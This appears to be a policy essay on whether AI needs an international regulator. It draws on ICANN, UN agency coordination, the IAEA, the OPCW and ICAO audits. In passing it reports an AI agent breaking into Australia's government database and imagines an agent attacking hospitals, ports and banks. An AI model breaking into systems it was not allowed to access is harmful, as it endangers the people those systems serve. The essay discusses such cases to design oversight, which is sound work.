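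In 1997 a group of internet, trademark and international organisations, including the ITU, drew up a plan for new domain names under a structure based in Geneva. The ITU was to keep the founding memorandum and invite others to sign. The US government opposed the plan, and in June 1998 its Commerce Department published a policy paper that called for a private non-profit corporation and ruled out management by governments or intergovernmental organisations. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) was founded in California that September.

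Companies, engineers and users' groups make policy in ICANN, while governments sit on an advisory committee whose advice the board can reject. Many governments disliked this, particularly because the US Commerce Department kept a contract with ICANN and had to approve changes to the master list of top-level domains. At a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, they settled for an annual Internet Governance Forum with no power to make rules for the internet.

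The dispute peaked at an ITU conference in Dubai in December 2012. Governments met there to revise a 1988 international telecommunications treaty that dealt mainly with how telephone companies exchanged traffic and paid each other. Russia and several Arab states proposed giving governments authority over internet names and numbers. They withdrew that proposal, but the final treaty contained new articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, and the conference attached a non-binding resolution about the ITU's role in the internet.

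The United States feared that governments would use rules on bulk messages as an excuse to control content. Before the conference ended, the House of Representatives voted 397 to 0 against giving governments control of the internet. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the treaty, 89 did so at the conference. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and most of the European Union were among the 55 that did not.

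The revised treaty took effect in 2015 for the states that accepted it, and the others continued under the 1988 version. Two later ITU expert groups failed to agree on whether to revise it again. In 2014 the US government offered to give up its special role if no government-led organisation replaced it. Its contract with ICANN lapsed in October 2016. The number of people online has more than doubled since the Dubai conference. When Ukraine asked ICANN in 2022 to disable Russia's domains, ICANN refused because it said its job was to keep the internet working. An organisation run by governments might have found it harder to stay out of the war.

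This record shows that states can reject a treaty organisation without wrecking the system it would have governed. It is weaker support for having no central body, because ICANN is a central body, though governments don't run it. The US government also influenced ICANN. In 2005 ICANN gave preliminary approval to a .xxx domain for pornography, but the Commerce Department forwarded complaints about it. The board then rejected the domain and gave final approval only in 2011.

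ICANN's rules are also unusually easy to enforce. A network that uses different names and numbers cuts itself off from the rest of the internet, so nearly everyone complies without being forced. An AI developer that skips a safety test suffers no such penalty and may gain a few weeks on its rivals.

The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which countries began to sign in 2001, is the closer precedent for harm done over the internet. Each member must make hacking a crime, help other members collect evidence, and keep a contact point open day and night. The convention has made cybercrime easier to prosecute without employing inspectors or regulating companies, so it too supports the case against a regulator. But Russia and China never joined, and criminal groups still operate from countries that do not pursue them.

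### Harm to people who have no vote

The argument from democracy works only if the people who bear the risks also choose the rules. Australians do not vote for the American officials who decide what OpenAI must do, even though an OpenAI agent got into their government's database. Brazilians and Kenyans are in the same position with any American or Chinese model. Keeping the rules national makes developers answer to voters in one country but gives people elsewhere no say.

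Opponents of a regulator can reply that each country should protect its own systems and that governments should warn one another of danger. Attackers of every kind exploit the same weaknesses, so repairing a hospital's network helps whether the intruder is a criminal, a foreign army or an AI agent. A regulator of frontier developers would do nothing about criminals or foreign armies. The United States has begun this work. According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), an executive order of 2 June tells the federal government to work with companies to modernise public and private information systems and "harden them against external threats". Countries can also bar a model from their markets.

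Injured countries have sometimes obtained redress without a standing regulator too. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail in British Columbia damaged farms across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States set up a tribunal, which in 1941 held Canada responsible and set rules for limiting and monitoring the smelter's emissions. The case is encouraging for AI because the tribunal changed how a private company operated. However, both governments had to consent, the source of the fumes was known, and the farmers waited more than a decade.

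The reply is strongest for attacks on computers, because defenders can often detect them and repair the damage. Even there, countries with money and specialists benefit most. A small state may receive a warning and have nobody able to act on it, or may receive no warning, since the channel announced in September links only Washington and Beijing. Market bans are also of limited use, because an agent can attack a foreign database without permission to sell anything in that country.

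The reply is much weaker for biological weapons. Vaccines take time, so a country cannot protect its population the way it patches software, and an outbreak that begins abroad will not stop at the border. A warning sent after a model has helped somebody make a pathogen comes too late to prevent its release. Foreign governments therefore have a legitimate interest in how developers test and restrict such models beforehand. The United States could satisfy that interest without any international regulator, through strict laws and credible evidence that companies obey them. A voluntary accord whose auditors report to company boards does not yet give other countries that evidence.

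## How well UN agencies have coordinated on shared problems

The case for leaving AI to the existing agencies depends on their ability to act together when one model causes problems in several fields. They have had to work together before, on problems including AIDS and food poisoning, and the UN has repeatedly investigated the results since the 1960s.

### Coordination without authority

Two bodies are supposed to coordinate the agencies. The Economic and Social Council, with 54 elected member states, can only send them recommendations. The UN Chief Executives Board, made up of the heads of 31 organisations, usually meets twice a year and works by consensus. Each head answers to a separate governing body, which sets the agency's budget and need not follow what the Board agreed. Health ministries dominate at WHO, agriculture ministries at the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and transport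 ministries at IMO. When ministries of the same government want different things, two agencies can work against each other while both follow their members' instructions.

The way UN agencies are funded also discourages them from coordinating. Voluntary contributions made up about 80% of the UN system's funds in 2023, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025). Donors earmarked over 85% of those contributions for specific purposes, or roughly two-thirds of all UN money. An agency that passes a task to a better-placed one may therefore lose the grant that pays for it. Donors could avoid this by paying into funds that several agencies share, but in 2023 less than 10% of voluntary money went to such funds, against the donors' target of 30%.

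The review measured overlap by counting how many parts of the UN cite the same resolution to justify their budgets. About half of the resolutions on development and a third of those on peace and security were cited by more than one part. These figures come from the UN Secretariat's budget, which leaves out the specialized agencies, and two offices can cite the same resolution while doing different jobs. Spending across the whole system is more informative. In 2023, an average of four organisations accounted for over 80% of spending on each of the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets governments have set for 2030, and up to 20 others shared the rest.

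The Joint Inspection Unit (2026) describes itself as the only external, independent oversight body for the whole UN system. Its inspectors can investigate any participating agency but can only recommend changes.

### From the Jackson study to UN80

In the late 1960s the UN Development Programme (UNDP) asked the Australian administrator Robert Jackson whether the agencies could handle twice as much of its aid money. *A study of the capacity of the United Nations development system* (Jackson, 1969) found that they were already overstretched. Jackson had searched in vain for a "brain" guiding the system, which he called "unmanageable in the strictest sense of the word". He recommended reorganising development work and giving UNDP much more power over it. Governments accepted part of the plan in 1970, but the agencies kept finding their own donors, and UNDP's influence over them declined.

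A commentary from the Union of International Associations, UAI (1970), warned that organisations specialised for one problem adapt badly to the next. Jackson wanted to rebuild the UN system around development, yet his study mentioned pollution only once. The commentary predicted that governments would soon set up an agency for pollution, and they created UNEP two years later. A UN reorganised around AI would probably also adapt badly to the next problem.

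In 2006 a panel led by the prime ministers of Pakistan, Mozambique and Norway tried again. Its report, *Delivering as One* (circulated by ESCAP, the UN's Asia-Pacific commission, as *Report of the Secretary-General's High-level Panel on System-wide Coherence*, 2007), counted more than 20 agencies working on water and energy and more than 30 with a stake in the environment. These agencies competed for limited money. Over a third of UN country teams included ten or more agencies, and in 17 of the 60 countries the panel analysed, the average agency had less than $2 million a year to spend.

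The panel still rejected a single UN entity. It argued that many agencies set standards and do research best when they work separately in their own sectors, and that mergers do not always improve results. Instead, it proposed one leader, one programme and one budget for the UN in each country. Governments tried this in eight countries, and reforms in 2018 gave the UN's country coordinators more independence from UNDP. According to the United Nations review, coordination has improved within countries but has not kept up at the global level. This matters for AI because most of the governance work, such as writing standards and comparing incidents, is global.

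Guterres began the latest attempt, UN80, in March 2025. Some large contributors had cut their funding or fallen behind on their dues, and the target for spending cuts is now about 20%, according to Inter Press Service's *Nature and the Environment* (2026). Part of UN80 deals with mandates, the more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and statements that UN bodies have adopted since 1946. Nearly 4,000 are still used to justify budget requests, and over 85% of these contain no instructions for reviewing or ending the work. Governments had tried to cut mandates as early as 1954 and again in 2006, when they got stuck examining them one at a time.

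On 31 March 2026 the General Assembly voted 168 to 4 for a public register of mandates and for review clauses in new ones, as Inter Press Service's *UN80* (2026) reports. The pseudonymous blogger casquebleu objects in *Thoughts on the UN80 mandate review* that mandates do not cause the duplication. The funding figures partly support that view. A government can use a register to see whether existing offices already do the work it plans to request, but a register cannot stop donors from funding another office to do the same work.

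Mergers have been modest so far. The General Assembly agreed to combine two UN training institutes, which should cut their staff by 26% and save up to $7 million, according to Arete News' *U.N. training merger to cut staffing by 26% under UN80 reforms* (2026). The Assembly has authority over such institutes, but it could not merge WHO with the FAO, because each has its own treaty and members.

### HIV/AIDS

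WHO had the obvious mandate for AIDS and started a special programme in 1987. The epidemic soon involved matters outside WHO's control, such as sex education, the rights of infected workers and the loss of teachers and farmers. UNICEF, UNESCO, UNDP, the UN Population Fund and the World Bank began their own programmes. Governments received competing advice, and donors grew tired of the rivalry.

The Economic and Social Council approved a joint programme in 1994, which opened as UNAIDS in January 1996 with those five organisations and WHO as its "cosponsors". A small secretariat collected data, set common targets and campaigned, while the cosponsors ran projects. The UNAIDS board has 22 voting governments, and the cosponsors and five civil society organisations sit on it without a vote. The secretariat also raised money for a joint budget and passed some of it to the cosponsors, which gave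 them a reason to cooperate. But the secretariat could not give them orders, because each still answered to its own board.

By 2024 about 31 million people were receiving HIV treatment, and annual deaths had fallen from a peak of roughly 2 million in 2004 to about 630,000. UNAIDS deserves some of the credit, since it supplied the figures and targets that governments and donors used. However, much of the foreign money came through PEPFAR, an American programme, and the Global Fund, which governments set up outside the UN in 2002. The price of the drugs had also fallen sharply. Nobody can say how much the UN's coordination affected the number of lives saved.

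The record is clearer for UNAIDS under UN80. In June 2025 its board approved a two-phase transition, with a review by June 2027 to prepare the second phase, and the Economic and Social Council took note in July. In September Guterres proposed closing the programme by the end of 2026 and moving its expertise into other UN bodies (UNAIDS, *Terms Of Reference PCB Working Group on the further transition and integration*, 2026). Leading board members complained that the proposal did not reflect the board's decisions and had confused donors and campaigners (UNAIDS, 2025). The UN action plan named Winnie Byanyima, the head of UNAIDS, as joint leader of the work to close the programme.

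The UNAIDS board unanimously rejected "sunsetting" on 26 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). It chose a smaller secretariat, or "hub", with four tasks: leadership and advocacy, coordination, data and targets, and support for affected communities. Cullinan (2026) reports in *UNAIDS Board Rejects 'Sunsetting', Opting Instead For Transformation* that the secretariat had already cut its staff from 608 to 294, and that the plan leaves technical work to the cosponsors, now ten UN agencies and the World Bank. The board's chair must report the decision to the Economic and Social Council. In November, southern African health ministers warned that disruptive reform could endanger the goal of ending AIDS by 2030 (UNAIDS, 2026).

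The Secretary-General could not close UNAIDS on his own, even though the UN had created the joint programme, and he had acknowledged from the start that governments and governing bodies would decide (UNAIDS's *Delivering to end AIDS by 2030 and sustain the HIV response beyond*, 2025). That independence protected a programme many poorer countries valued. It also means that a joint AI programme would be hard to close or redesign once it had a board and supporters, unless governments wrote an end date into its mandate.

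### The environment

UNEP began in 1972 with a mandate to coordinate environmental work across the UN, but governments gave it neither authority over the agencies nor a dependable income. They then negotiated hundreds of environmental agreements, many with their own secretariats and conferences. The climate and desertification secretariats are in Bonn, the biodiversity secretariat is in Montreal, and the endangered species trade secretariat is in Geneva. In 2008 the Joint Inspection Unit found that fragmentation and the lack of a clear division of labour were weakening the system. Some treaties worked against each other. For example, the Montreal Protocol led industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are greenhouse gases that the Kyoto Protocol aimed to limit. Small countries also struggled to attend every conference.

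Frank Biermann's work on fragmentation in environmental governance informs the AI debate. To remedy that fragmentation, he proposed in *The Case for a World Environment Organization* (2000) that governments turn UNEP into a specialized agency with its own legal standing and a more reliable budget. The agency could bring the treaty secretariats together, prepare new agreements and help poorer countries carry them out. Biermann contrasted environmental governance with trade, labour and health, each of which had a strong central organization.

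In *The Case against a New International Environmental Organization* (2003), Adil Najam argued that UNEP had done fairly well for its size and that reformers had mistaken a political failure for an organisational one. Rich countries had promised poorer countries money and technology in exchange for cooperation on the environment, and had not kept the promise. He thought a new organisation would have the same reluctant members, and that arguing over its design would use up time members could spend on the substance.

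Governments never tested Biermann's proposal. The 2006 panel wanted UNEP to have "real authority", and in 2007 France gathered 46 countries in support of a UN environment organisation, but the United States, China, India and Russia did not join. At the Rio summit in 2012, the European Union and many African states pressed for a specialized agency. UNEP is still a programme, though the summit gave every country a seat on its governing body and promised it more money from the UN's regular budget.

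Later events support Najam on the large disputes. UNEP's assembly, which now represents every country, launched negotiations on a plastics treaty in 2022, but talks in August 2025 ended without agreement because oil producers and their opponents disagreed over limits on plastic production. Better coordination could not have settled that disagreement. Biermann has the stronger case on smaller matters. Three treaties on hazardous chemicals and waste have shared most of their secretariat since 2011 and hold their conferences together, which saves money and lets delegates deal with a chemical under all three at once. Governments could do this because the subjects were closely related and few governments had anything to lose.

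### Food safety

Food standards matter to both farmers and doctors, so the FAO and WHO could easily have written competing ones. Instead, in 1963 they set up a joint commission, the Codex Alimentarius ("food code"), which now has nearly 190 members. It writes standards on such things as labelling, hygiene, additives and how much pesticide may remain on fruit.

The work is divided in a way that avoids most turf wars:

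1. Members propose a standard, and the commission decides whether to start work on it.
2. Independent scientists, whom the FAO and WHO convene together, assess the risk. For a pesticide, they estimate how much a person can safely eat.
3. A specialist committee drafts the standard. A member government hosts the committee and pays most of its costs.
4. Governments comment on the draft, usually in two rounds.
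5. The full commission adopts the standard, by consensus if possible and by vote if not.

The arrangement gives the FAO and WHO something to produce together and one place to settle disagreements. It can also respond to scandals. In 2008, Chinese dairy suppliers were caught adding the industrial chemical melamine to milk, which made about 300,000 children ill. In 2010, the commission adopted limits for melamine in infant formula and other food.

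Codex food standards are voluntary, but WTO rules have encouraged countries to follow them since 1995. A country that follows Codex is presumed to comply with the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, while one that sets a stricter limit may have to justify it scientifically. Exporters and customs officers in different countries therefore have good reason to use the same limits.

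Linking the commission's standards to trade also made some votes bitter. In 1995 the commission approved limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, and in 2012 it approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 to 67. The European Union lost a WTO case over its ban on hormone-treated beef but kept the ban, accepting trade retaliation for years. The commission is the best example of cooperation between agencies, but it did not resolve this disagreement about values.

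### Animal and human health

Three agencies share responsibility for diseases that pass between animals and people. WHO deals with patients, the FAO deals with farming, and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), which is outside the UN, sets standards for animal disease. After bird flu spread across Asia in the early 2000s, the three built a shared warning system, and in 2010 they agreed how to divide responsibilities. This approach is known as One Health.

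For years, however, no organisation had clear responsibility for disease risks in the wildlife trade. The convention on trade in endangered species is meant to protect animals from extinction, so a common bat with a dangerous virus falls outside its purpose. UNEP joined the partnership only in 2022, two years into the COVID-19 pandemic. The four organisations then published a joint plan for 2022 to 2026, but they have no shared governing body or substantial shared budget, so each must persuade its members to pay for its part.

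The agencies that work together on antibiotic resistance agreed on the science, but governments dropped a numerical target for farm use that would have cost farmers money. Heavy use on farms helps to breed bacteria that resist treatment in people, so health ministers want limits that agriculture ministers may oppose. WHO members adopted a global action plan in 2015, and the FAO and WOAH backed it. At a UN meeting in 2024, leaders agreed to aim for 10% fewer deaths linked to resistant bacteria by 2030. An earlier draft had also proposed cutting the use of antimicrobial drugs in farming by 30%, but the final text asks only for a meaningful reduction.

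Efforts against rinderpest, a cattle plague, went better. The FAO coordinated vaccination campaigns, WOAH certified countries as free of the disease, and in 2011 they declared it eradicated. The two organisations had separate jobs, a good vaccine and a clear end point, and farmers and governments both wanted the disease gone.

### Seafarers stranded by COVID-19

Ships kept sailing when countries closed their borders in March 2020, but crews could not get off them. By the end of the year about 400,000 seafarers were stuck at sea after their contracts expired, and a similar number were waiting ashore to replace them. Some had been on board for more than a year, although the ILO's Maritime Labour Convention in effect limits a continuous stay to less than 12 months.

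Each agency was responsible for part of the problem. IMO dealt with the ships, the ILO with the contracts, WHO with the risk of infection and ICAO with the flights home. They responded quickly. In early May 2020 IMO sent governments detailed procedures, written by the shipping industry, for changing crews safely. Later that month IMO, the ILO and ICAO jointly asked governments to treat seafarers as key workers and let them travel. In March 2021 WHO joined them in a call for early vaccination.

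These efforts did not open any borders to seafarers, because immigration and health authorities controlled visas, quarantine and landing rights and had little contact with the maritime officials who attend IMO. In December 2020 an ILO expert committee concluded that governments were breaking the labour convention, and the General Assembly asked them to designate seafarers as key workers. By mid-2021 only about 60 countries had done so. The number of stranded seafarers fell to around 200,000 in spring 2021, then rose again as the Delta variant spread.

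The agencies coordinated well, but this made a limited difference because the failure was within national governments. A single UN agency for transport and health would have faced the same closed ports. The lasting change came through the ILO's treaty, whose members agreed in 2025 to require key-worker status for seafarers. That amendment is due to take effect in December 2027, more than seven years after the crisis began.

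### Why some of these efforts worked

| Problem | Who could make a joint decision | What made others act on it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food safety | The Codex commission | WTO trade rules | Standards in wide use, with a few bitter disputes |
| HIV/AIDS | The UNAIDS board, though not for the cosponsors | Shared targets, joint money and campaigners | Good data and common goals |
| Environment | Nobody across all the treaties | Varied by treaty | Conflicting rules and slow repairs |
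| Animal and human health | Nobody; four organisations agree joint plans | Mostly persuasion | Sound guidance, weak on farming |
| Seafarers | Nobody during the crisis | Mostly persuasion | Fast advice, slow relief |

The FAO and WHO gave Codex a definite product and one commission to approve it. The other arrangements had to coordinate activities, which is harder because agencies can count any meeting as coordination. Baumann and Patz (2026) make a related point about the whole UN in *VN-Reform*, arguing that governments should treat it as a means of solving clearly named problems.

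Joint decisions had little effect unless somebody outside the agencies had a reason to follow them. Exporters followed Codex standards because they needed them to reach foreign markets, but ports lost very little by refusing tired crews, even when every relevant UN agency disapproved. Supporters of the sectoral approach can fairly argue that a central body would meet the same indifference. Supporters of a central body can reply that the environment treaties conflicted because nobody had the job of comparing them before governments signed, which a central organisation could at least have done.

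Five cases cannot establish how often agencies succeed. These are famous partly because things went wrong, while successful cooperation attracts little attention. After Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014, for instance, ICAO took up the problem of tracking aircraft over oceans, and in November 2015 an ITU conference set aside radio frequencies so that satellites could do it, but few people outside aviation noticed. The cases also lack a comparison, such as the same epidemic handled by a single agency. And they are an imperfect guide to AI, because none involved a few private companies holding most of the information the agencies needed.

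### The agencies' joint work on AI

Two groups under the UN Chief Executives Board coordinate the agencies' work on AI. The Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which wrote the Board's white paper, deals mainly with policy. A separate task force, set up after a joint session in October 2023, covers the agencies' own use of AI. Its founders wanted a "more cohesive and forward-looking framework" for the UN system (UN Chief Executives Board, 2024). Neither the groups nor their parent committees can order an agency to drop a project.

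ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) lists 729 projects from 53 UN entities, up from 406 a year earlier. Part of the increase may come from better reporting, since six entities contributed for the first time. The agencies submit the entries themselves, so the list can help a WHO official discover that UNICEF is building a similar tool, but it would take an audit to establish how many of the projects repeat one another. No public audit of duplication in the UN's AI work appears to exist, though the rapid growth and earmarked funding are reasons to expect some duplication.

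Cooperation looks most promising where two or three agencies share a defined task. ITU and WHO spent five years working out how to test AI for health, and in 2023 they joined the World Intellectual Property Organization in a standing initiative on AI for health. Like Codex in its early years, this work involves technical experts, a common product and no great conflict between the ministries involved.

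An accident with a frontier model would look more like the seafarers' crisis. If an AI agent broke into hospitals, ports and banks in one week, WHO, IMO and the Financial Stability Board could issue sensible warnings to their own sectors, but they would depend on the developer and its government for the facts, just as IMO depended on immigration officers. The UN's new scientific panel could explain the danger afterwards. The agencies could prepare now, without a treaty, by choosing one agency to receive reports and agreeing on what each would do with them. Governments would have to provide shared funding and give their delegates in each agency the same instructions.

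UN agencies could also try to build an AI version of the Codex Alimentarius, the international food standards set under the FAO and WHO. Several agencies would approve common tests, and trade rules would give countries a reason to use them. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade already requires members to base their product rules on relevant international standards where they can. But that agreement covers goods, and a model that people use over the internet may count as a service.

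## What bodies with one subject and inspection powers have achieved

Each specialized agency, such as ICAO or WHO, is the central body for its own field. Supporters of the sectoral approach cite these two as evidence that existing agencies can govern a technology or a threat. But no other organisation writes worldwide safety rules for civil aircraft, so ICAO's record is evidence about single bodies as much as about sectoral ones. The same is true of the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which are not specialized agencies but can send inspectors into their members' territory. The record of these bodies is the best available test of what a central AI inspectorate could do.

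### The IAEA's slow start

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency to the General Assembly in December 1953. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, had failed because of the Cold War, and Eisenhower wanted to avoid another argument over worldwide inspection. He suggested a bank to which governments would contribute nuclear material from their stockpiles. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for peaceful uses. As the bank grew, the United States and the Soviet Union would have less material left for bombs.

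The bank came to nothing. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, the United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the form that can fuel a bomb, while the Soviet Union pledged 50 kg and the United Kingdom 20 kg. Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960. Fischer, a diplomat who helped draft the IAEA's statute, called the bank a "technical fix" that could not work until the United States and the Soviet Union decided to disarm.

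By the time the statute took effect in July 1957, the agency had lost most of its purpose. Uranium was plentiful, and a UN conference in 1955 had revealed most of the nuclear secrets the agency was supposed to share. Fischer recalls in *Looking back* that board members spent week-long meetings arguing about matters such as who should represent China. The staff kept busy helping developing countries and promoting peaceful uses of radiation.

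Safeguards, the checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, began with an agreement on a small Japanese reactor in 1959. *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007) describes the general rules of 1961, which required inspectors to give at least a week's notice of a routine visit. The host government chose their port of entry and their route, and could have officials accompany them everywhere. The Soviet Union compared the system to a spider's web that would trap developing countries, but changed its mind in 1963, mostly because it worried about West Germany's nuclear programme. Within five years of that change, the IAEA had rules for almost every type of nuclear plant.

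The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 made safeguards much broader. Members without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to put all their nuclear material under IAEA inspection. West Germany and Japan feared industrial espionage and resented that their nuclear-armed competitors did not have to accept inspectors. They won two concessions in the system the IAEA's board approved in 1971. Inspectors would visit only plants that a government had declared, and would normally see only agreed "strategic points" inside them.

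Non-nuclear states that stayed outside the treaty could no longer get nuclear material from its members unless the material was under safeguards. Fischer notes that this meant the United States could not legally fuel Belgian, Italian and West German reactors until those countries ratified the treaty, which they did in 1975.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had ratified the NPT in 1969 and accepted inspections. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a research centre where they had regularly checked the declared reactors. The 1971 system compared a government's declarations with the contents of the declared buildings, so it could detect the removal of uranium from those buildings but not the construction of undeclared ones.

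The Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq. *Dismantling the Iraqi Nuclear Programme*, a history of these inspections, credits the IAEA with finding and dismantling the programme and setting up a monitoring system that could have contained any attempt to rebuild it. Political disputes ended the inspections in 1998. Inspectors returned in late 2002, and in March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme. The report was correct, but the United States and its allies invaded two weeks later.

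In 1992, IAEA inspectors took samples in North Korea which indicated that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the false declaration 14 years before the test, but other governments could not agree on a response that changed North Korea's course.

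In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a country's safeguards agreement. A government that accepts it must report much more, including uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit places outside the declared plants, often at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to test for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

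By the end of 2024 the protocol was in force in 137 of the 182 countries with comprehensive safeguards, according to the IAEA. For 75 of the 137, the agency concluded that all nuclear material, declared or not, was in peaceful use. It was still evaluating 61 others. In countries without the protocol, it can confirm the peaceful use only of material the government has declared.

The failure in Iraq made the IAEA stronger, which is evidence against Cihon and colleagues' fear that a central body's failure would discredit later proposals. Von Knebel observes in *Case Study* that a series of failures in the agency's history led to stronger and more effective measures. However, it took a war to expose Iraq's programme, and governments then needed six years to agree on the protocol. An AI inspectorate that learned in the same way could miss several generations of models.

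### Staff and money

The IAEA employs about 2,500 people (Di Sario, *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, 2026). Its regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million is for nuclear verification (IAEA, *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, 2025). In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field. It also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought over 2,800 satellite images (Xinhua, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*, 2026).

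This is cheap for a worldwide inspectorate, but members have frozen the budget without allowing for inflation, while the amount of nuclear material to check keeps growing. The United States and China together owe 45% of the annual budget and have often paid late (Pearls and Irritations, *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources*, 2026). The EU complained that €124.2 million in dues for 2025, nearly a third of the total, was still unpaid. Members lose their vote only when they are more than two years behind. In June 2026 IAEA head Rafael Grossi warned that the agency might become unable to meet its legal obligations.

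An AI inspectorate funded the same way would depend on the two governments whose companies it most needed to inspect. States could reduce that dependence by charging the companies, though inspectors would then rely on the industry for their salaries.

### Iran

In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Years of inspections, sanctions and negotiations followed. In 2015 Iran agreed to give inspectors unusually close access in exchange for relief from sanctions, but the United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021.

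The protocol's powers had already helped inspectors find man-made uranium particles at three places Iran had never declared, according to a statement by Grossi from the IAEA (2025). On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA has still not seen the Isfahan plant and does not know exactly where it is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

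The agency measures its success in such cases against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material with which a country might be able to make one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the diversion of this amount within a month. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) puts Iran's stock at 440.9 kg on the day the bombing began. At 60% enrichment, this is about ten significant quantities. Seventeen months later, the inspectors still could not establish where the uranium was.

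Inspectors stopped work in Iran altogether when another war began in February 2026. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Refusing inspections has had consequences for Iran, since the UN's earlier resolutions against it, including sanctions, took effect again in September 2025, although Russia and China dispute this. Iran still has not given way. In a letter that the IAEA (2026) quotes, it argued that acts of aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable.

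Iran had hidden nuclear work long before anyone bombed its nuclear sites, so the attacks do not explain its whole record. But they give other governments reason to fear that sites they declare to inspectors could become targets. One of the countries that want inspectors to return also bombed the sites. The IAEA can only report the problem, because it has no authority to punish offenders, as a Toynbee Prize Foundation review (2024) of a recent history of the agency stresses.

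Over a longer period the record looks better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspectors deserve some of the credit, because they let neighbours such as Argentina and Brazil check that neither was building a bomb. But many countries also had allies to protect them, and Fischer thought that each country's sense of security mattered more than any control on technology.

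### Chemical weapons

The NPT never subjected its five recognised nuclear powers to the same inspections as other members. They choose which of their plants to open to the IAEA. This seriously weakens the comparison with AI, because the two countries with the leading AI developers are among the five.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is a better precedent. It bans chemical weapons for every member and requires members to declare and destroy their stocks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 500 staff in The Hague, and its inspectors watched the destruction on site. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian or American. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, eleven years after the convention's final deadline. By then inspectors had verified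 the destruction of every declared stockpile.

The OPCW also inspects private companies. Its inspectors have made more than 4,000 visits to chemical plants because many ordinary industrial chemicals can be used to make weapons. A company may cover equipment or withhold papers to protect its trade secrets if it shows in another way that it is complying. AI companies have much the same concerns about secrecy, although inspectors can recognise a forbidden chemical more easily than a dangerous ability in a model. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join.

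Syria tested the organisation harder. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened to bomb Syria, and Russia and the United States agreed on an alternative. Syria joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of them left the country in June 2014, during a civil war. Few inspectorates have achieved as much in so little time, but this one had the support of two major powers, and a threat of force helped it.

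Syria's declaration was incomplete. Sarin killed dozens more people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and a joint UN and OPCW investigation blamed the government. Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigation. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither measure made the government cooperate, and inspectors gained much wider access only after rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

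On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger tool for finding hidden weapons. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory. No member used this right in the convention's first 25 years, even though several accused others of cheating. A country that demands an inspection risks that inspectors will find nothing and that the accused country will demand one in return. An AI treaty with a similar right would need to let someone other than a rival government invoke it.

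### ICAO's safety audits

Since 1999, ICAO's auditors have checked whether each government can supervise aviation properly. ICAO does not inspect airlines or aircraft. Its auditors use several hundred standard questions about the country's laws, the training and number of its inspectors, how it licenses pilots and certifies airlines, how it investigates accidents, and whether it corrects the problems it finds.

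ICAO publishes each country's scores by subject, and other governments can see the detailed findings. The audited government proposes a plan to correct its weaknesses. If auditors find an immediate danger, such as airlines flying with certificates they should not have received, ICAO records a "significant safety concern". It publishes the concern if the government does not resolve it in time.

In early 2015, ICAO auditors found that Thailand's aviation authority had not properly certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers before ICAO published the concern that June. In December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which barred Thai airlines from opening new American routes. Thailand set up a new regulator and recertified its international airlines. ICAO withdrew the concern in October 2017, though the United States did not restore its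 rating until 2025. ICAO imposed no penalty itself, but its findings gave other countries grounds to act, and access to their airports was valuable enough to make Thailand respond.

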